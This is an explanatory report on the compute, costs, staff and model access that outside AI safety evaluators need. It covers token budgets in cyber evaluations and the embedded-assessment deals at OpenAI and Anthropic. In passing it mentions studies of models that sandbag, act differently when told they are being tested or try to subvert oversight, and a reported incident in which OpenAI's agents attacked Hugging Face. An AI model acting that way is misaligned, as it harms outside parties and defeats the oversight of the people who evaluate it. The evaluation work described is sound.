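Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, steps or hours. Until recently the exact limit made little difference, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during that month on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps.

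Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, suggests why agents keep solving more tasks as their budgets grow. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The data came from 20 models for the software tasks and 11 for the hacking tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the time, so agents with a fixed token budget run out on the longest tasks first.

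AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is steeper than the trend AISI fitted, in which token use scales with human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. Under that trend, a 40-hour week would take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, or perhaps 100 million. Token estimates for week-long tasks are therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

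The token budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, here the length of task it completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised AISI's estimate for hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

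McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds outside hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The AISI-led team ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on 398 tasks from five benchmarks, using the same simple agent software. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 23,880 attempts. In only five of the ten attempts at each task, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right.

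The first four columns show the team's results, averaged over models. The last column scales each gain to a tenfold increase in tokens, so the rows are comparable.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
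| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say both software benchmarks have little to gain beyond the usual budgets, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the budget grew by only a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

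Other studies also found that the value of extra tokens depends on the task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but at larger budgets they gained no faster than they would have from repeated independent attempts. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models and found that about 14 million extra tokens led to only one more solved problem on the hardest benchmark, which could easily be chance. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that more compute helped agents attack computer systems but did much less for agents investigating attacks.

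### What 10 billion tokens cost

The token budgets in these studies count both input and output tokens. An agent calls the model after every step, and each call includes the conversation so far, so the budgets count the same text many times.

Suppose an attempt consists of 200 calls. In each one, the model writes 2,500 tokens and receives 2,500 more from its tools. When the conversation gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which keeps the average input at 47,500 tokens. The 10 million tokens then divide as follows:

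- 0.5 million tokens that the model writes
- 1 million tokens of new input
- 8.5 million tokens of input that the model has read before

Caching stores the intermediate results for text the model has already read, so the processors don't recompute them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million tokens for input, $1 for cached input, $12.50 for adding text to the cache and $50 for output. Without caching, one attempt with 9.5 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens costs 9.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $120. With caching, 8.5 million of the input tokens come from the cache and 1 million are added to it, so the attempt costs 8.5 × $1 + 1 × $12.50 + 0.5 × $50 = $46.

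The next table gives the cost of all 1,000 attempts. OpenAI charges a fifth as much for its smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, and we assume the same ratio applies to adding text to the cache.

| Tokens in the run | GPU-hours on the reference model | Cost at $3 an hour | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion, all written by the model | 5,560 | $16,700 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 5% written, no caching | 1,160 | $3,500 | $24,000 | $120,000 |
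| 5% written, with caching | 370 | $1,100 | $9,200 | $46,000 |

For an evaluator running its own hardware, the safer figure to plan with is 5,600 GPU-hours, or a little over seven days on 32 H100s. The lower estimates assume that the processors stay as busy as in the standard estimates, but agents often wait for tools. Attention over 47,500 tokens also adds about 40% to the arithmetic, and the cache takes up memory that the model needs.

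The API estimate depends heavily on how much the model writes. On MLE-Bench, where agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million, or 11% of the total, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). If the model wrote 10% of the tokens in the Astra run, the run would cost about $71,000 with caching. Each pass of MLE-Bench also needs 1,800 GPU-hours for the models that the agents train, which a token count leaves out.

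Records of actual spending suggest lower costs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's users paid an average of $1.65 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 when their prompts had 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. The list price was $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At $1.65 per million, 10 billion tokens cost $16,500. Astra's list prices are 1.7 to 2 times those of GPT-5.5, so the same run would cost about $30,000 on Astra.

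Cached input costs 10% of the normal input price on Astra and 5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Caching would lower the input cost of the same run on Opus 5.5 from $38,000 to $6,700.

Most attempts also stop before they reach the token limit. In its tests with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 for the average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. The total is still large because a good test needs many attempts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, less than $2 each. Running every attempt eight times to measure reliability would have cost about $320,000.

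### How many attempts are enough

Ten attempts are far too few for an evaluator to tell whether fine-tuning has raised a model's success rate from 5% to 10%. A model with a 5% success rate fails all ten 60% of the time, and one with a 10% rate fails all ten 35% of the time.

The usual approximation for the number of attempts needed in each of two conditions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

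p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 attempts per condition.

| Success rates to tell apart | Attempts per condition | GPU-hours for both conditions | Astra, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 73 | 810 | $6,700 |
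| 10% and 20% | 197 | 2,190 | $18,100 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 4,800 | $39,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 25,800 | $213,000 |

The last row shows how many attempts it takes to study rare behaviours. Comparing a model with a fixed threshold takes fewer attempts, because only one rate is uncertain. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% threshold takes about 185 attempts.

The formula treats the attempts as independent, but attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. A success rate of 5% could mean that the model always solves 5 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. If the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks, the 1,000 attempts provide less information than 1,000 attempts at different tasks would:

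effective attempts = total attempts ÷ [1 + (attempts per task − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 attempts are worth only about 180. More tasks with fewer attempts each would then be a better use of the budget. The problem is smaller when the evaluator compares two versions of a model on the same tasks, since differences in difficulty affect both.

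The score also depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that AISI mainly reports pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt has a pass@10 of 40%, and one with a 10% chance has 65%. Pass@k is useful when an attacker could try repeatedly and recognise a success. An employer who needs the agent to work every time would want the share of tasks it solves in every attempt. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight.

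Ten attempts of 1 million tokens can also give a different result from one attempt of 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed total budget into ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same change raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse. An evaluator therefore has to use the same split in every condition.

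### Comparing several fine-tuned versions

An evaluator might study whether fine-tuning changes how a model behaves when told it is being tested. The experiment compares the original model with four fine-tuned versions, and each model gets two prompts, one that mentions the test and one that doesn't. With 1,000 attempts for each of the ten combinations of model and prompt, the experiment uses 100 billion tokens, takes up to 55,600 GPU-hours and costs up to $167,000. At the upper end, it would run for over ten weeks on 32 H100s.

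Training the four versions with LoRA on 100 million tokens each takes only 76 GPU-hours, about 0.1% of the total.

| Cost | What multiplies it | Amount in this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | tasks | 100 tasks |
| Training | fine-tuned versions × training runs for each | 76 GPU-hours for one run each |
| Running the attempts | versions × prompts × tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt | up to 55,600 GPU-hours |
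| Checking transcripts | total attempts | 10,000 transcripts |

Running several LoRA versions hardly increases the memory requirement, because they can share one copy of the original model. Fully fine-tuned versions can't share a copy, so the evaluator would have to load them one at a time or rent more machines.

Two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. To check for this, the evaluator could train each version three times, using 228 GPU-hours in all, and divide the 1,000 attempts per prompt among the three copies. Giving every copy its own 1,000 attempts would raise the total to 260 billion tokens and $433,000.

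More comparisons also mean more false alarms. An evaluator who compares nine combinations with a baseline needs a stricter threshold for each comparison to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. With a standard correction, distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 720 attempts per condition instead of 430.

One set of long attempts can give the success rate at every smaller token budget. McFadyen and colleagues did this by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. METR (2026) cautions that this works only if the agent would behave the same way under a smaller limit. An agent told it has little time may use a different strategy.

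Evaluators can run the two-prompt comparison on a closed model through its API. On Astra, this would cost about $92,000 with caching. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page says that fine-tuning is closed to new users, so a new evaluator would need an open model or special access to compare fine-tuned versions.

### Ways to spend less

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that keeping only tasks that earlier agents had solved 30 to 70% of the time cut the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, with little effect on how the agents ranked. *EarlyEval* (2026) trained a program to predict whether an attempt would succeed and to stop the attempt once the result seemed clear. This saved tokens on three benchmarks while largely preserving the agents' scores.

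Both methods are better suited to ranking agents than to measuring the most a model can do. The first discards the hardest tasks, where a new and dangerous ability would show up. The second might stop an attempt that would have succeeded after 40 million tokens. It seems reasonable to use them for pilot runs but not for the final test.

Waiting would save more, since Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. But an evaluator who waits learns about a dangerous ability only when many other people can also afford to use it.

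### How to tell that the budget was too small

The clearest sign is that the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tried. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the last doubling:

slope = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

A curve counted as flat if its slope was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 30% at 5 million tokens to 33% at 10 million, the slope is about 10 points (3 ÷ log₁₀ 2), so 33% is only a lower limit on what the model can achieve with more tokens. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

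Checking that the curve is flat takes many attempts. At a slope of 1 point, only 0.3% of attempts succeed in the second half of the budget. If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds that late, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which is just enough to call the curve flat. With 100 attempts and no late successes, the slope could still be as high as 10 points.

Evaluators can also look at why attempts ended. On TerminalBench, 34% of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath only 6% did, and the software stopped the rest because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped those attempts much. A flat curve can also result from a time limit, a cap on steps or poor summaries of earlier work, so evaluators should check these before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

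Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker, but the success rate can keep rising well past that budget. In the example above, doubling the budget from 5 million to 10 million tokens could raise the cost per success by up to 80%, but it also produces successes that the smaller budget missed.

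AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from smaller runs. Until such methods are reliable, an evaluator who lacks the compute to reach a plateau should publish the whole curve and the limits used. Few do so. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, 42 gave no token limit, so readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the budget.

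## Engineering, model access and where the work can run

The estimates so far assume that the software works and that the evaluator has access to the model. A team doing most of these jobs for the first time will probably spend more on engineers than on GPUs. If the model is closed, the team can't start unless the developer agrees.

### What the engineers have to do

An evaluator has to split any model that doesn't fit in one machine. There are several ways to do this:

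- By layer. With four machines, each holds 15 of the reference model's 60 layers. They pass on only the activations, about 14 KB per token, but the later machines wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones at the end. If a team uses p machines and cuts each batch into m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1). With four machines this is 75% for an uncut batch and 16% for 16 pieces.
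- Within each layer. Every GPU holds a slice of each weight matrix. The GPUs have to combine their results at every layer, which works well only over the fast links inside one machine.
- By expert. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and tokens travel to whichever GPUs hold theirs. If many tokens need the same expert, the other GPUs wait.

Large jobs usually combine these methods. The best combination depends on the model, the network and the length of the text. With a poor one, the job runs out of memory or leaves much of the hardware idle.

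Reinforcement learning also needs someone who can spot numerical mismatches like those that disrupted the training of Ring-1T and MiniMax-M1. A less experienced team might notice only that the score had stopped rising.

Reading activations requires modifying a serving program that someone else designed for speed. These programs discard intermediate results as soon as the next step has used them, mix many requests in one batch and spread each token's calculation over several GPUs. An engineer has to copy out the right activations and label them by document and position without making the GPUs wait. At the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2 Thinking, one machine produces about 200 MB of activations per second from a single layer, which one fast disk can write. Saving all 60 layers of the reference model at that speed would produce 12 GB per second, and the disks and network would probably become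 the bottleneck.

The data then have to reach the machines that train the dictionary. Over a connection that sustains 10 gigabits per second, the transfers take:

| Data from the reference model | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, at two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| One layer's activations, 3 billion tokens | 43 TB | 10 hours |
| One layer's activations, 40 billion tokens | 570 TB | 5 days |
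| All 60 layers' activations, 40 billion tokens | 34 PB | 10 months |

Shuffling is harder than copying, because the data don't fit in any one machine's memory. Anthropic's engineers named shuffling as one of their main challenges in a 2024 account of scaling up interpretability.

Hardware also fails during long jobs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 1,000-step RL run in the worked example has roughly a one-in-four chance of an interruption. Training a 16-million-feature dictionary for one layer with full multiplication would be interrupted about once on average, and training one for each of the 60 layers would be interrupted about 60 times. Rented machines may be less reliable than Meta's.

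A team saves its progress regularly so that it can recover from a failure. With full fine-tuning of the reference model, each save is about 14 TB and takes 23 minutes at 10 GB per second. A LoRA adapter and its optimiser state total 140 GB and take 14 seconds to save at the same speed.

### How many people and how long

Few published accounts include the number of person-months a project took, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate it. Apollo, which tests whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, to do an assessment using OpenAI's existing systems.

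The staff figures below are rough estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They assume capable engineers who haven't done the job before, at $25,000 per person per month including overheads. The compute costs come from the earlier estimates.

| Work on a model of about a trillion parameters | Staff (estimate) | Staff cost | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA through a hosted service | 1 person, 2 weeks | $12,500 | under $500 |
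| LoRA on four rented machines, 15 runs | 2 people, 1–2 months | $50,000–100,000 | $850 |
| Dictionary for one layer, 1 million features | 2 people, 3 months | $150,000 | $8,300 |
| RL run of 1,000 steps | 3 people, 4–6 months | $300,000–450,000 | $38,400–120,000 |
| Dictionary for one layer, 16 million features | 3 people, 4 months | $300,000 | $164,000 |

Staff cost more than compute in every row, so any saving in compute has to be weighed against the staff time it takes. Sparse kernels would cut the compute cost of the last row by about $127,000, which would pay for only five person-months. If writing and testing the kernels takes longer than that, an evaluator who wants a single dictionary should accept the wasted arithmetic. For all 60 layers the saving is $7.7 million, so the kernels are clearly worth writing.

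A second project on the same model needs much less labour because the team can reuse its code. Open training software also reduces the labour needed. AI agents can do some of the work, but their results can be unreliable. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

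### Three ways to get access

An evaluator can hold a copy of the weights, use fine-tuning or activation tools that the developer hosts, or send staff to work at the developer.

| | Evaluator holds the weights | Developer hosts the tools | Staff work inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for compute | the evaluator or its funder | depends on the agreement; ordinary customers pay by the token | usually the developer |
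| Who secures the weights | the evaluator, unless they are already public | the developer | the developer |
| What work is possible | any experiment the hardware can run | whatever the tools support | whatever the agreement allows |
| What the evaluator can verify | every result from the model it holds | its own inputs and outputs | data and records the developer lets it see |
| Who can repeat the work | anyone with the weights and hardware | anyone with the same access | the developer, or another team it admits |

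Evaluators are most independent when they hold the weights. They can rerun any experiment, and a critic with the same weights can check the results. But they still can't tell from the weights how the developer trained the model, or whether the public product uses the same weights and filters.

With hosted tools, the evaluator has to trust the developer about which model the service runs. The evaluator can check that training had some effect, for example by adding an invented fact to the training data and asking the tuned model about it, but can't rule out that the developer changed something else.

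An evaluator working inside the developer's company can see evidence that no outside test provides, such as training data and logs of the model's behaviour during training. But it depends on the developer for nearly everything, including which files it can open and how much it can publish.

### Why a public supercomputer doesn't open a closed model

A supercomputer can run a closed model only if the developer copies the weights to it. Copying them takes less than half an hour on a fast connection, but the developer would have to entrust its most valuable file to a shared facility and to that facility's administrators and other users.

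The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice commits developers who accept it to register every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights during transport and storage, decrypt them only into temporary memory and restrict physical access to the machines. These rules don't forbid keeping a copy of the weights at a public facility, but a centre shared by many research groups would have to set aside a separate, guarded part of the machine, and the developer would remain responsible for what happened there.

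The weights are also useless without software that implements the model's design. A developer that runs its models on chips designed by Google or Amazon might have to adapt that software for the public machine, which would reveal the architecture. Anthropic does not share its models' architecture even with METR staff who work inside the company.

Public computers could still do part of the work on closed models if developers exported activations. Training a dictionary doesn't require the weights, so a developer could collect one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, send the 43 TB to a public facility, and let the evaluator train the dictionary there. The developer would pay only for collection, about $840 on the reference model. It might refuse, because the activations reveal the model's width and could help someone copy the model. The evaluator would also have to trust that the activations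 came from the right model, and would need the developer again to test what changing a feature does.

### What open models can stand in for

Without the developer's help, an evaluator can do this work only on open-weight models. These are good enough for developing methods. The auditing games for sandbagging depended on an open-weight model because the researchers had to build the sandbagging models themselves. Open-weight models are also the right ones to study when assessing what a criminal could do with downloadable weights.

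They provide much less evidence about a particular closed model. Whether that model hides an ability or behaves differently when it detects a test depends on its own training, and another company's model may not do the same.

Open models also lag in ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss-120b suggest a slightly longer lag in biology and cybersecurity, because o3, which OpenAI released four months before gpt-oss-120b, still did better overall.

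A lag of a few months can matter. An evaluator working with a model from August 2025 would have missed AISI's finding in November that new models had begun to make good use of large token budgets. The lag behind unreleased models is even longer, because developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them.

### Which access each kind of work needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a common vocabulary for such arrangements. It separates access to the model, information about the model and time to test it, and combines these into three levels. The last column of this table matches those levels to the kinds of work estimated here.

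| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Work it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's reasoning; filters switched off | basic facts about training, system prompt and tests, with more on safety measures | at least 20 business days | large evaluation runs |
| AL2 | adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, and token probabilities | adds test methods and settings | at least 20 business days | supervised fine-tuning |
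| AL3 | adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | adds detailed training data and full internal reports | more than 20 business days | probes, dictionaries and RL of the evaluator's own design |

A loss function is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. An evaluator who can't choose it is limited to the kinds of training the developer offers, which may not include RL.

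Evaluators can do all of this without the weights leaving the developer's servers, by sending training data or requesting activations through an interface. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer AL2 now, because OpenAI has allowed fine-tuning on custom data before and ordinary technical and legal safeguards can manage the security risks. They are more cautious about AL3, because access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model.

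Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data from its operator, might eventually make such access safer. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must first become more efficient for large computations.

Outside evaluators have often had less than AL1 access. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company gave outside laboratories early checkpoints of GPT-5 (versions saved during training). As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access (full access to a model's internals) on a closed model.

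More access can partly make up for less time. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible token can get the model's chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly from a single pass, instead of estimating it from many samples. This helps less with agents, because the probability of completing a long task depends on thousands of tokens and on what the tools return.

The framework does not include compute, so an agreement could qualify as AL3 and still leave the evaluator without the GPUs to train a dictionary. Charnock and colleagues also assume that the number of staff stays the same as time increases.

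### What the EU Code asks developers to provide

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mentions compute. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who drafted it expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Developers that sign must give evaluation teams adequate resources, and an appendix describes what this includes:

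- compute budgets that allow for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs"
- enough staff, though for outside evaluators the developer may accept their own assurance on this
- an engineering budget and support, including to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores artificially
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests
- access suited to the tests, where appropriate including activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures

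Another appendix extends these resources to independent outside evaluators. The developer must use such evaluators unless its model is similar to one already judged safe, or it has searched early and found nobody qualified. It must not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs or outputs without permission.

Under the Code, the developer, not the evaluator, is responsible for ensuring there is enough compute. But it gives no number of GPU-hours, and "adequate" is open to disagreement. The only figure that looks firm is a period of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a minimum, but the Code offers it as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

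Whether 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, are enough depends on how many processors the team has. The experiment with five versions of a model and two prompts takes up to 55,600 GPU-hours on the reference model. That would require 83 H100s running day and night for all four weeks, or 165 if the team spends half the time preparing the tests and analysing the results. The LoRA version of the 1,000-step RL run would take 15 days on 32 H100s by the basic estimate, but about 45 days if it ran as slowly as DeepSeek's figures suggest.

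A third provision gives a better idea of how much compute might be adequate. The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, and to at least match what the relevant misusers could do. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an adversary with at least $1 million of compute. An evaluator who needs to match that adversary could reasonably ask for a similar budget. The argument is weaker for a closed model unless the developer sells fine-tuning, because misusers would otherwise have to steal the weights to fine-tune it.

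### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators about as much access as its employees have, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outsiders to assess and the principles they should follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication.

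Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic would pay for that work directly, while the non-profits it was talking to would use their own funding. Anthropic said the standards for funding and access were not yet settled.

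Anthropic has since admitted six METR employees. They have company hardware and office space and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

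The reported terms don't specify whether METR can fine-tune models or how much compute it can use. The ban on architecture information could hinder interpretability work. Anyone who reads raw activations learns the model's width from the length of the vectors, so Anthropic would have to make an exception or provide a tool that returns only processed results.

OpenAI's agreements came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The terms differ:

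| Assessor | Subject | Compute | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | whether models try to subvert oversight | OpenAI provides what independent testing needs | selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | "agreed" resources | checkpoints from that run, for sampling |
| Transluce | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI pays | a handful of models, at least one internal |
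| Goodfire | internals of models during training | not stated | "deep access" to internal models and systems |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo and Transluce "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". OpenAI has not said how much compute that is. The access it describes for Apollo and METR consists of models, data and records, and METR may also design its own elicitation experiments. These could include fine-tuning, but the announcement doesn't say so.

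ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that assessors can also see some source code. METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. A small team with that access could start a fine-tuning run on systems that already work, which would remove most of the engineering labour estimated above.

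Goodfire's work appears to go beyond what Charnock and colleagues found in January, since an outside organisation is examining the internals of a closed company's models. It is less clear that this is an independent evaluation, because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

Several critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from it. thezvi notes that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI defends the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

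Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI pays for compute and supplies the devices and infrastructure. The team has six weeks from early December and can use some of its own tools and tests. The listed forms of access do not include fine-tuning. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

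OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Only the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. However, Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If Transluce asks to train a model or read the model's activations, outsiders should be able to learn whether OpenAI agreed.

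## What university groups and independent evaluators hold

A typical academic AI project can use about four GPUs, usually for days at a time, even at a university that owns hundreds. Independent evaluators such as METR run on donations, and AI companies give them some free access to models.

### What one academic project can use

The most detailed figures come from Khandelwal and colleagues, the university group behind the Pythia timings. In April 2024 they asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries what one person or one project could use:

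- The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could keep four for weeks, or use 8 to 16 for days.
- The most popular types were the RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory, the A6000 with 48 GB and the A100 with 80 GB. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.
- 41% had no way to run one job across several machines. 24% had InfiniBand, a fast type of link between machines.
- 85% had no budget for cloud computing.
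- 66% rated their access to GPUs at 3 or less out of 5. One said the wait could reach two or three days, and another said it was much longer before deadlines.

The group timed the training of Pythia-1B at 8 days on four H100s and 18 days on four A100s, so an A100 is a little less than half as fast as an H100. At that rate, four A100s provide about 300 H100-hours in a week, and 16 provide about 1,200. Memory is also limited, at 320 GB across four A100s and 96 GB across four RTX 3090s.

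Price partly explains the lack of cloud budgets. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The real difference is smaller, because Amazon's price includes power, cooling and upkeep, while the purchase price covers only the hardware. But universities often pay those bills centrally, which makes buying look cheaper to the research group than it is.

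The sample was small and self-selected. The group recruited people over three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. About 60% of respondents were PhD students, who may not know everything their lab could pay for. Even in a random sample of 50, the 41% without multi-machine support would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the 10% with H100s are about five people. Researchers who were unhappy with their computers may have been more likely to respond, which would make access look worse than it is.

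*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an earlier survey, found similar results. It covered people in universities and companies who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Of the respondents, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, and 2.2% had 1,000 or more.

Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field, but people still rely on them. Allen and Taufer's November 2026 article, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cites the 2024 results as its evidence on academic access to GPUs.

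### What newer papers report

More recent evidence comes from the GPUs that researchers list in their papers. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs, after testing it on 400 hand-labelled papers.

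Among the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two, about 52% used three to eight, and 11.7% used nine or more. In 2020, nearly half used one or two. The median paper's hardware became about 14 times faster over the period, mainly because of newer chips and a shift to several GPUs per project. In 2025, that hardware had a combined peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s. H100s began to appear in 2024 but had not overtaken A100s by 2025.

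Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), an MIT-led team, also arrived at four GPUs in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. That was the median across 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more than the rest.

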